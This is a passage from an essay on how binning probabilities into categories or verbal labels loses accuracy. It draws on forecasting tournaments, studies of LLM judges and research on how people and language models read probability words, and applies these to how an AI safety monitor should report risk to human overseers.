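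The losses are also hard to see in practice. With 1,000 forecasts, a perfect forecaster's score falls between 0.154 and 0.179 in 95% of simulated runs, depending only on which events happen to occur. A loss of 0.0017 is too small to notice against that variation. To measure the loss in accuracy from its categories, a company should score the same sessions twice, once with the original probabilities and once with the category values. It would learn very little from comparing this month's categories with last month's probabilities.

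### What happened when researchers rounded real forecasts

Real forecasts are neither perfectly calibrated nor evenly spread. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers entered percentage probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The analysis covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

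The team scored the forecasts as typed, then rounded each one to the midpoint of its category and scored it again. With three equal categories, for instance, everything above 67% became 83.3%. For each question, they worked out by what percentage the Brier score had got worse. These are the averages across questions:

| | Brier score before rounding | Official US scale (7 unequal categories) | 7 equal | 3 equal | 2 equal |
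|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year. A three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and a two-category scale corresponds to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not.

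For the whole group, using seven categories reduced accuracy only slightly. The average loss of 1.9% with equal categories varied so much between questions that it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, though the median loss of 1.2% is. Using only three or two categories loses much more accuracy.

The official scale did better than seven equal categories. Its categories are 5 points wide at the two ends and 25 points wide for "unlikely" and "likely". By the formula, those wide categories would raise the average loss to about 0.0033 if forecasts were evenly spread, nearly double that of equal ones. But 19% of the forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0 or 100%. Seven equal categories turn a 0 into 7%, while the official scale turns it into about 3%. The position of the boundaries relative to the forecasts can therefore matter as much as the number of categories. A monitor's scores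 will usually be even more concentrated near zero than these forecasts were.

The 562% is an average, and a few questions with very small scores can raise it a lot. A superforecaster who says 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two categories, the 2% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but a loss of only 0.06. Better forecasters still lose more by the median, but the gap is smaller. The median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and 1.7% on the official scale, compared with 0.9% on that scale for all forecasters.

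### Why better forecasters lose more

Good forecasters lose proportionally more accuracy when their probabilities are grouped, partly because their error scores are smaller to begin with, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage. They also make more use of justified extreme values, which lie far from the midpoint of a wide category. The differences between their probabilities also reflect real differences in likelihood, and grouping removes those differences within each category.

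A derivation by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, makes this precise. They studied weather forecasts and didn't assume calibration. Suppose that, within a category, the observed frequency of the event rises by b percentage points for each point that the forecast rises. If the software replaces each forecast with the category's average forecast, their result can be written as

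loss = variance of f within the category × (2b − 1)

Calibrated forecasts have b = 1, so merging them worsens the Brier score by the full variance within the category, as before. If b is 0, the differences within the category are noise, and removing them improves the score by the same amount. At b = 0.5, merging leaves the score unchanged. This gives a more exact answer to Lowenthal's question about whether small differences in probability mean anything. If a monitor gives one group of sessions a 2% probability of violation and another group 7%, merging them worsens the score only if violations are more than 2.5 percentage points more common in the second group.

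Stephenson and colleagues tried their method on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts scored 0.19 as issued and up to 25% worse when their probabilities were grouped into a few categories.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before finer ones stopped measurably improving accuracy. For the average superforecaster, the number was about 11. Education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted who benefited from precision. An hour of training in probability, working in a team and answering more questions did predict it, although a small loss of accuracy from coarser categories is also easier to detect in people who answered more questions.

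This suggests that the same set of categories can lose more accuracy as AI monitors improve. A company might reasonably pick three levels for a monitor whose scores are mostly noise. If it later installs a much better monitor but keeps the three levels, the overseer will benefit from only part of the improvement.

These numbers may not apply directly to AI monitors. Friedman and colleagues point out that the tournament didn't randomly assign anyone to answer in words, so they used rounding to approximate what people would have done with a verbal scale. The forecasters were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. They predicted future events, whereas a monitor usually judges something that has already happened. Friedman and colleagues expect fine distinctions to be easier about the past and present than about the future, which would make their estimates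 conservative, but they had no data to check this.

Midpoint rounding also assumes that readers take each category to mean its midpoint. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, avoided this assumption by asking people what probability a text conveyed and scoring their answers. The texts were 237 predictions from 14 published documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. The readers broadly agreed on which predictions were more confident, but one reader's answers averaged 71% and another's averaged 62%. At least one of the two was therefore off by 4.6 points or more on average. By the formula, that error alone reduces accuracy by at least 0.002, slightly more than sorting evenly spread forecasts into seven categories does. Midpoint rounding probably gives a lower limit on the accuracy lost when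 people read words.

### When rounding improves the score

Grouping helps when the category's value is closer to the true chance than the original number. Suppose a forecaster says 99%, the true chance is 90%, and the category's value is 93%. Grouping changes the squared error by (0.93 − 0.90)² − (0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0009 − 0.0081 = −0.0072. With this forecast and category value, grouping helps whenever the true chance is below 96%.

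The tournament data contain traces of this effect. With seven equal categories, the highest has a midpoint of 93% and the lowest 7%. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in those two categories, rounding improved the score by 0.5% on the median question but made it 3.4% worse on average. Rounding probably helped on the typical question because people were a little too sure, but did more harm on some others, where they were right to be nearly certain. Superforecasters had better grounds for their extreme forecasts, and rounding made their scores 32% worse at the median and 86% worse on average.

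Language models often need this kind of protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 79% of the time when it stated 100%. Showing 93% instead would cut the penalty for error from 0.044 to 0.020, but correcting the number to 79% would remove the penalty. If a company has enough checked cases to correct the monitor's numbers, it should do that first and then decide separately whether to group them. Without such cases, using coarse categories at the extremes is a crude but workable way to reduce the penalty.

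Categories can also help when checked cases are scarce. Pooling the few sessions the monitor put at exactly 7% with sessions given similar probabilities yields a steadier estimate of how often they contain violations, though it adds some bias. But the company can pool sessions to check the monitor and still show the overseer the original number.

### When a judge has to pick one answer

The Brier score evaluates each forecast separately. Many AI judges instead rank several candidates, and coarse scores make those rankings less accurate by creating ties. One common use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer.

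Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by "recovery". This is the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge actually delivers:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74. A judge that always identifies the best answer has a recovery of 100%. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random and recovery is 0%, even if that score describes the set fairly.

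Landesberg calculated how recovery changes when the judge's underlying noise stays the same and only the number of score levels, or bins, changes:

| Score levels | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

A judge that reports its score in 100 levels does nearly as well as one that reports a continuous score. With 20 levels it loses 2.7 points, and with five it loses 16.8 points, or 29% of what the continuous judge achieved. Starting from 20 levels, each halving of the number of levels multiplies the loss by about 2.5, whereas it would multiply the loss in Brier score by four on evenly spread forecasts.

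These figures show the effect of binning in isolation, and the real judge did much worse. GPT-5, scoring answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, had a recovery of 21.0%. It used only about 20 different values, so forcing its scores into 20 bins changed nothing. Two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. (The advantage of a 0–20 scale for eliciting confidence is a separate matter, because there the scale changes which number the model gives.)

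GPT-5 could often tell the tied answers apart. Landesberg asked the model to directly compare the answers in 3,662 pairs that had tied even though one answer had a higher reference rating. It chose one in 98% of cases, with 78.5% accuracy. Across the full set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, comparison doesn't reliably improve recovery. In a small test of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini had to choose among four answers, and recovery was 12.3% when it compared every pair, against 26.2% from ordinary scores.

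*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same compression in other models. Three judges scored the same 15,406 answers in several formats. The team measured how much of each scale a judge used by calculating the chance that two random answers would get the same score. If that chance is 10%, the scale works like one with 10 equally used levels. By this measure, the judges effectively used 7 to 10 levels on the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 on the 1–5 scale. With a pass/fail verdict, several answers tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, compared with 40% to 47% on the 0–100 scale.

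A common statistic can hide the accuracy lost by grouping. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and one version, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and a pass/fail judge accepts A and B. The judge's tau-b is about 0.82, but a system that follows it, choosing at random between A and B, picks A only half the time. For two of the three judges, pass/fail had the highest tau-b of all the formats. Anyone comparing reporting schemes should check how the comparison treats ties.

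Gondara and colleagues then trained 66 models on data selected using one judge's scores. They found no reliable difference between the formats in the quality of the resulting models. Pass/fail scored slightly below the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the experiment could only detect gaps of at least about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate. The result may also have little bearing on monitoring. A training set needs many good examples and it hardly matters which ones, so choosing randomly among acceptable answers does little harm. But an overseer who has time to review only ten of 100 sessions marked Low has to pick the ten that most need review.

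Sorting scores into two categories can also hide changes in those scores. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats a pass/fail verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with a cutoff. If every score moves proportionally towards or away from the cutoff, no verdict changes. Cole constructed 14 such shifts from a judge's results on mathematics and science answers. All 14 were detectable with three grades, but none with pass/fail verdicts. The statistical model behind the analysis failed on a set of health questions, so three grades may not be enough everywhere. But the basic problem doesn't depend on that model. If a monitor alerts at 10%, its estimates for sessions below that threshold could rise from 1% to 8% without triggering an alert.

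### Why the Brier score understates the loss for rare events

An error of 4 percentage points carries the same Brier penalty wherever it occurs. This is reasonable near 50%, because 46% and 50% are much the same for most purposes, but it isn't reasonable near zero. A category that runs from 0 to 5% would include both 0.01% and 4%, yet among 10,000 sessions 0.01% means one violation and 4% means 400.

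*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says it is impossible and another says its chance is 1 in 400. The first gets the better Brier score, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, since the first forecaster has ruled out something that will eventually happen, and argues for abandoning the Brier score. He admits that his case rests on intuition rather than proof. The intuition seems sound for a monitor, because an overseer who sees 0% has no reason to investigate.

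Jewson's alternative is the logarithmic score. In its simplest form, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the expected penalty for the error is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This depends heavily on the ratio between p and r when p is small. Here are two errors of the same size in percentage points:

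| True chance | Stated chance | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.01% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.01% | 0.0016 | 0.201 |

The logarithmic penalty for the second error is about 60 times as large.

The same difference appears when software groups sessions. Suppose the Low category holds 10,000 sessions, of which 9,900 have a true chance of violation of 0.01% and 100 have a true chance of 4%. About five sessions contain violations, and about four of those are among the 100. If the company tells the overseer that Low means 0.05%, the category's true average, the Brier score is 3% worse than if it had shown the individual probabilities, and the logarithmic score is 60% worse. An overseer who saw the individual probabilities could read the 100 riskier sessions and expect to find four violations, while one who saw only the label would have to pick 100 at random and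 would find a violation about one time in twenty.

The logarithmic score also has drawbacks. If a monitor states 0.01% for a session that contains a violation, it gets a score of 9.2, and if it states exactly 0, the score is infinite. When violations are rare, a few such sessions can largely determine the average. Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0% and 100% in their data to 1% and 99% before they could use this score. It also made rounding look more helpful for extreme forecasts, with a median improvement of 7.5% instead of 0.5%, because it penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily.

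Another way to avoid infinite scores is to set a floor and treat any probability below it as equal to the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that with a floor of 0.1%, honest probabilities no longer always get the best expected score. A forecaster who says 0 receives only the floor's penalty when wrong and no penalty when right. Saying 0 therefore scores better on average than reporting the true probability whenever that probability is below about 0.27%, and most of a monitor's sessions may fall in that range. Neither score accounts for the harm from a missed violation, so a company also has to measure how much worse its decisions become.

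Safety engineers often define categories for small probabilities by ratio. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, adjacent likelihood bands typically differ by a factor of ten. Bands of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10% would put 0.01% and 4% two bands apart. These bands are still coarse. If the matrix also bands severity by factors of ten, the risk within a single cell can vary 100-fold. Tenfold steps also work badly at the top of the scale, where one band would run from 10% to 100%. Evenly spread forecasts in that band would lose 0.0675 on average, more than three times the loss from two equal categories. A monitor that has to report both faint suspicions and near-certain violations would do better with tenfold or smaller ratio steps below 10% and equal-width steps above it.

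## How people read probability words

The estimates of how much accuracy is lost by grouping probabilities into categories mostly assumed that readers take each category to mean its midpoint. When the label is a word, many readers take it to mean something else, and they disagree about what. The evidence comes from people reading about drug risks, climate change and military threats, and none of these studies used an AI monitor. The basic findings probably carry over, because a monitor would use the same words. The main difference is that a survey participant sees each word once or twice, while an overseer who sees the same five labels hundreds of times, and finds out what the sessions contained, may learn what the labels mean.

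### Averages agree better than people do

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected 20 studies in which people put numbers on 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly between studies, although the questions and settings differed.

The averages also follow a rule. Adding "very" halves a phrase's distance from the nearer end of the scale. Adding a negative such as "un-" also halves the distance, but moves the phrase to the opposite end. "Likely" averages about 69%, which is 31 points short of certainty, so the rule gives 84.5% for "very likely" and 15.5% for "unlikely". The actual averages are 85% and 16%. Halving again gives about 8% for "very unlikely", which also matches the actual average.

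On average, people read "likely" as 69% and "unlikely" as 16%, so the two words are not symmetric around 50%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive phrases are generally closer to 50% than their negatives, except for phrases containing "chance". Official scales tend not to reflect this. The US intelligence scale defines "likely" as 55–80% and "unlikely" as 20–45%, so the average reading of "likely" falls within its range, but the average reading of "unlikely" falls below its range.

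Individual readers vary much more than these averages do. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked roughly 30 Canadian and 25 British intelligence analysts how well different probabilities fitted a set of phrases. The table gives the average best-fitting probability for each phrase. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how far individual answers typically were from that average.

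| Phrase | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 23% (31) | 17% (32) |
| Very unlikely (British version: highly unlikely) | 19% (25) | 18% (27) |
| Unlikely | 31% (29) | 28% (28) |
| Likely | 69% (25) | 74% (20) |
| Very likely | 83% (17) | 83% (11) |

On average, the Canadians gave "remote chance" a higher probability than "very unlikely", while the US scale ranks it lower. The spread for "remote chance" is so large that a few analysts must have given it very high numbers, and some of them may have misunderstood the task. But *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 924 members of the public, and they also disagreed about the low phrases. The standard deviation was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for monitoring, because most of what a monitor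 reports has a low probability.

"Possible" is the main exception to Mosteller and Youtz's stable averages. It meant distinctly different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, gives a range of 17% to 89% for the word, with an average of 42%. "Possible" is literally true of anything that isn't impossible, so some people use it for remote chances and others for fairly good ones. An overseer who reads the alert "possible credential theft" learns what the threat is but almost nothing about how likely it is.

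Adding an adjective to a probability word doesn't necessarily make it clearer. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports the results of an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. "Realistic possibility", officially defined in the UK as a 40–50% chance, produced the most varied answers of any phrase. People also split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely, and some ranked two phrases one way and then gave them percentages in the opposite order. The participants chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but people interested in probability words are unlikely to be worse than average at interpreting them.

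### What shifts a reading

People take the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, a finding Ulmer and colleagues trace to a 1986 study by Wallsten and colleagues. This can make an overseer count the base rate twice. Suppose one session in 100 contains a copied access key, and the monitor estimates a 7% chance that a particular session contains one. That estimate already reflects how rare copied keys are. If the report uses "unlikely" instead of the number, an overseer who knows copied keys are rare may read it as perhaps 1% and skip a session worth opening.

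In several experiments that held the base rate constant, people took the same words to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found in 2006 that "possible" sounded more likely when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers hedge more out of politeness when the consequences are serious, and listeners correct for this. An overseer could make the same correction when reading an AI monitor's report, even though the monitor may have no reason to soften bad news. For example, an overseer who reads "possible" as more likely because a stolen key is serious, and then weighs the harm separately, counts severity twice.

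Copied keys are both rare and serious, so the two effects work against each other. It would be hard to predict which is stronger for a given overseer, and giving a number avoids having to guess.

Phrases also have a direction. "Some chance" makes people think of reasons the event might happen, while "doubtful" makes them think of reasons it might not. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was called "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. So the choice of phrase could affect people's decisions even if everyone agreed on what each phrase meant in percentages.

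A monitor could describe a 7% probability as "some chance that the agent copied a key" or as "doubtful that the agent copied a key". The first wording suggests that the overseer should open the session, and the second that they should move on. Most official scales use negative phrases for their entire lower half, where nearly all of a monitor's reports would fall. A monitor that used such a scale would keep discouraging the overseer from looking, even at sessions that are well worth ten minutes of reading.

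### Publishing a scale

A bounded word scale such as Kent's is meant to fix the meaning of each word by defining it. Several organisations have adopted such scales, with differing definitions. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | NATO | UK Defence Intelligence, as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
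| Very (or highly) unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Very (or highly) likely | over 90% | 80–95% | over 90% | 75–85% |

American and British analysts following national rules call an 82% chance "very likely", but the same analysts call it "likely" when writing for NATO. An overseer used to one scale may apply its definitions when reading another.

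David Budescu and colleagues ran a series of experiments on the IPCC's scale. Participants read sentences from its reports, such as one calling more frequent heat waves "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors had in mind. In a 2012 study, 21% of best estimates fell in the official range when people saw only the words, 19% when they could consult the table of definitions, and 30% when the sentence included the range. The average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44% and 54%.

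Budescu's team then repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. About 27% of best estimates matched the scale when participants had a link to the table, and 40% when the range was in the sentence. Participants clicked the link about one time in eight.

The IPCC's definitions are probably partly to blame for these misreadings. "Likely" means anything above 66%, including the "very likely" range above 90%, but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90%. The ranges at the extremes are also narrow, so someone who reads "very likely" as 85% counts as wrong. Wintle and colleagues cite another study in which people's readings were less drawn towards 50% when the text gave both ends of the range, as in "0–33%" instead of "<33%". Showing both ends would be an easy change to a monitor's interface.

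The ranges in the US intelligence scale don't overlap, and people do better with it. Wintle's team showed each of their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. They randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the words, another had a link to the scale, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and the last saw the range printed beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant.

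The team's main measure compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing their overlap by the total span they cover. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, considered this too harsh. A participant who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80%, but scores only 15/25, or 60%. Mandel and Irwin divided the overlap by the participant's own range instead, which gives 100%. They also dropped answers in which the minimum was above the maximum, whereas the original team had reordered the two values.

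| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimates in official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range beside the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The revised measure is fairer to people who give precise answers, but it can be too lenient. A reader who thinks "likely" means 56–57% gets a perfect score even if the author meant 79%. On every measure, printing the range beside the word helped far more than linking to it, but about one in six best estimates still fell outside the printed range.

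Most people who were given a way to look up the definitions didn't use it. Of those with the link, 47% opened the scale, and they did so for two of the eight statements on average. Of those with the hover feature, 46% said they had used it, although the instructions had pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap on the original measure was 44% for the link and 49% for hovering. If a company puts its definitions behind a help icon, many overseers will probably never read them.

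### Words, numbers or both

If the printed range conveys most of the meaning, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, ranges and both together in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, each of whom read one assessment of the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. The assessment used a word from the NATO scale ("likely" or "unlikely"), the word with its range, or the range alone. Participants had seen the scale just beforehand and could look at it again before answering.

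| Format | Best estimate in official range | Overlap with official range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 6% |

Adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. When people saw only the word, the median reading was at or near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Reviewing the scale improved agreement for the word-only group, but they still did worse than people who saw the range in the assessment. The scale's numerical definitions also hardly mattered, since participants who saw NATO's words listed in order without numbers made best estimates that were about as accurate.

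Many of the 50% answers may have meant "I don't know". About 11% of the word-only group gave 50% as their best estimate and as both the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have meant. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these readers can't convert the word into a number at all. These readers weren't noticeably less numerate than the rest. Even with everyone who answered about 50% removed, the word-only group gave less extreme estimates than those who saw only a range.

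The experiment probably exaggerates how badly people read words. Its assessment said it was likely, or unlikely, that "half of these civilians" would survive (or die, in another version), and some people may have taken "half" as the probability. But readers of the numerical formats also saw "half", and few of them answered 50%. Wintle's participants did better without a scale, with 59% of their best estimates in the official range. The survival and death versions produced similar answers, so not every change of wording affects how people read a probability.

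Adding a word to a low probability can make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read that a side effect was "common", with a frequency of up to 1 in 10, and others saw only the frequency. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more and varied more in their answers. Readers evidently took "common" to mean well above 10%. The study tested patient information, and "common" was a particularly misleading word, but the result shows that a bad label can mislead people even when the correct number is next to it.

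Printing the official range can also mislead readers into thinking it is an estimate for the particular case. In their re-analysis, Mandel and Irwin give the example of a report that an attack is "likely [55%–80%]". The brackets define the word "likely", but a reader may think the analyst has worked out a range of 55% to 80% for this attack. The analyst might believe the probability is 75–85%, which straddles two categories.

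The same problem arises if a monitor computes 7% and reports "very unlikely (5–20%)". The overseer sees a range that comes from the scale and doesn't show how uncertain the monitor is. At the bottom of the US scale, "almost no chance" covers 1–5%. In the access-key example, a session is worth opening above 1.7%, so even a reader who understood the range couldn't tell whether to open it. Printing the computed number, such as "7%", avoids both problems. If the company also wants to show a range, it should be the monitor's range for that session.

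### Scales built from readers' own usage

Official scales might work better if they followed how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues tested this by building scales from survey answers. Their simpler method plots respondents' best estimates for two neighbouring phrases and puts the boundary where the two distributions cross. Their fuller method considers how well each probability fits each phrase and puts the boundary at the probability that fits both phrases equally well.

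The researchers built scales for the IPCC's terms from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. Between 41% and 50% of best estimates fell in the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's own. They built the intelligence scales from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. Agreement was 79% with the fuller method, 58% with the simpler one, 53% with the US scale and 56% with the UK scale. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US scale than to the UK one.

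Some of this improvement comes from widening the ranges at the ends. The fuller method's "very likely" runs from 75% to 100%, two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's range, so more answers will fall in it even if people interpret the phrase the same way. "Likely" runs from 40% to 75%, so it includes events that probably won't happen. A scale like this describes how people talk, but it may be of little use to someone who has to report that one session has a 0.1% chance of a violation and another 7%, because both count as "very unlikely" (0 to 15%).

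Wintle's team suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges, perhaps 0–1%. But their participants read "almost no chance" as higher than its official 1–5%. There may also be too few words, since people tend to produce only five or six probability terms when asked, while the best forecasters in the tournament studied earlier could use about 11 numerical categories. Inventing more phrases for small probabilities would probably confuse people more than showing the probabilities would.

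### The case for words

Despite decades of this research, people still use probability words, partly because writers find them easier to produce. In a study of US National Weather Service tweets, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. Readers, on average, prefer numbers, so the choice of format often suits the writer rather than the reader. A person who summarises a monitor's reports for a manager will also be tempted to use words.

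Vague words can be an honest way to express a rough estimate, and an analyst may feel that "likely" fits better than "70%". Numbers can also be rough, and Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners usually understand round figures as approximate and take a figure such as 52% as precise. If a monitor shows "7.31%", readers may think the estimate is more precise than it is, which "about 7%" would avoid. A range such as 5–10% can also show how rough the estimate is, although people may interpret it to suit their existing views. Mandel and Irwin cite research finding that people interpret a range more consistently when it includes a best estimate.

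Readers with weak number skills struggle with official word scales, even though some organisations use words because they worry that these readers won't understand percentages. In both Wintle's survey and Mandel and Irwin's experiment, less numerate people's interpretations of the words matched the scale less closely. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they don't support the idea that a word scale helps people who find numbers difficult.

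Resistance to numbers can also fade. Alan Barnes promoted numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit where he worked, from 2004 to 2011, with phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, because these might look like the result of a scientific calculation. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. Because he championed the practice, his account is better evidence that an organisation can make the change than that the change improved its decisions.

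### Testing the false-rigour objection

Barnes's colleagues raised the most serious objection, which is that percentages make a guess look scientific. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived testable predictions from the objection. If it is right, percentages should make decision makers more willing to approve risky actions. Percentages might also strengthen whatever view people already lean towards, or make people less willing to wait for more information.

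In the study, 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online read one or more of three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Some participants read the analysts' judgments in words and others as percentages. Everyone used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

Percentages did not consistently increase support in any scenario. Among the online participants, average support was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage rescue, average support was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, and willingness to wait was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. Favourable percentages did not raise support for the favourable proposals, although they should have if numbers strengthened people's existing leanings.

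The paper's claim that decision makers are more cautious when they see numbers goes somewhat beyond the results for officials. Among the 208 officials in the other group, who saw all three proposals, average support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The clear drop in that group was again for the hostage rescue, in the version with middling odds.

The choice of numbers may explain part of the caution. Friedman and colleagues converted each word to the middle of its range on a scale with seven equal steps. In the hostage proposal, the hostages were "likely", or 65%, to be at the site, and a rescue was "very likely", or 80%, to succeed if they were. Multiplying these gives a 52% chance of success, compared with 59% using Mosteller and Youtz's average readings of 69% and 85%. The risk of harming civilians was "unlikely" in one version and 35% in the other, but people read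 "unlikely" as 16% on average. The words therefore probably made the plan look better than the numbers did. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how people react to precision, and it repeats the Bay of Pigs problem on a small scale, because the words made a risky plan sound safer than the analysts meant.

Both versions also included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. With that warning, numbers didn't create false confidence. A bare "7%" on a monitoring dashboard has no such warning, so the experiment can't show how people would react to it.

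People did make less accurate estimates when they had to give numbers. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. For a fair comparison, the researchers replaced every answer with the average number for the matching phrase. The percentage group's Brier scores were 14% worse among officials and 11% worse online, although other ways of converting the phrases gave smaller gaps, down to 4%.

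The people who used percentages were too sure of themselves. Officials' answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they gave numbers and 19 points when they chose words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Among people who scored better than the median, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

The overseer's tendency to overstate matters less in AI monitoring, because the model produces the probability and the overseer reads it. It matters more if a company asks overseers to enter their own probability after reviewing a session, perhaps to collect checked cases for correcting the monitor's numbers. Practice would probably help, since Friedman found in his later study of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

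## How language models read and choose probability words

Another language model may sort, merge or summarise the day's monitor reports before a person reads them. That model has to interpret the monitor's probability words and choose its own. Large models turn a probability word into a number about as well as people do, but they are much worse at choosing a word that matches their own confidence.

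### Turning a word into a number

In an early study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some English probability words but not others.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven probability expressions, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

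On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. They differ most from people on "possible", which they read as about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. They also read most of the other words as somewhat higher than people do. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. If that difference is split equally between the two words, a typical model reads "unlikely" as about 21%, compared with 16% for people. The upward shift may be slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence is weak.

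A 5-point difference is small compared with the disagreement among people, but it is a bias in one direction. When a model writes "unlikely" for a 21% chance, readers will, on average, think the risk is lower than 21%.

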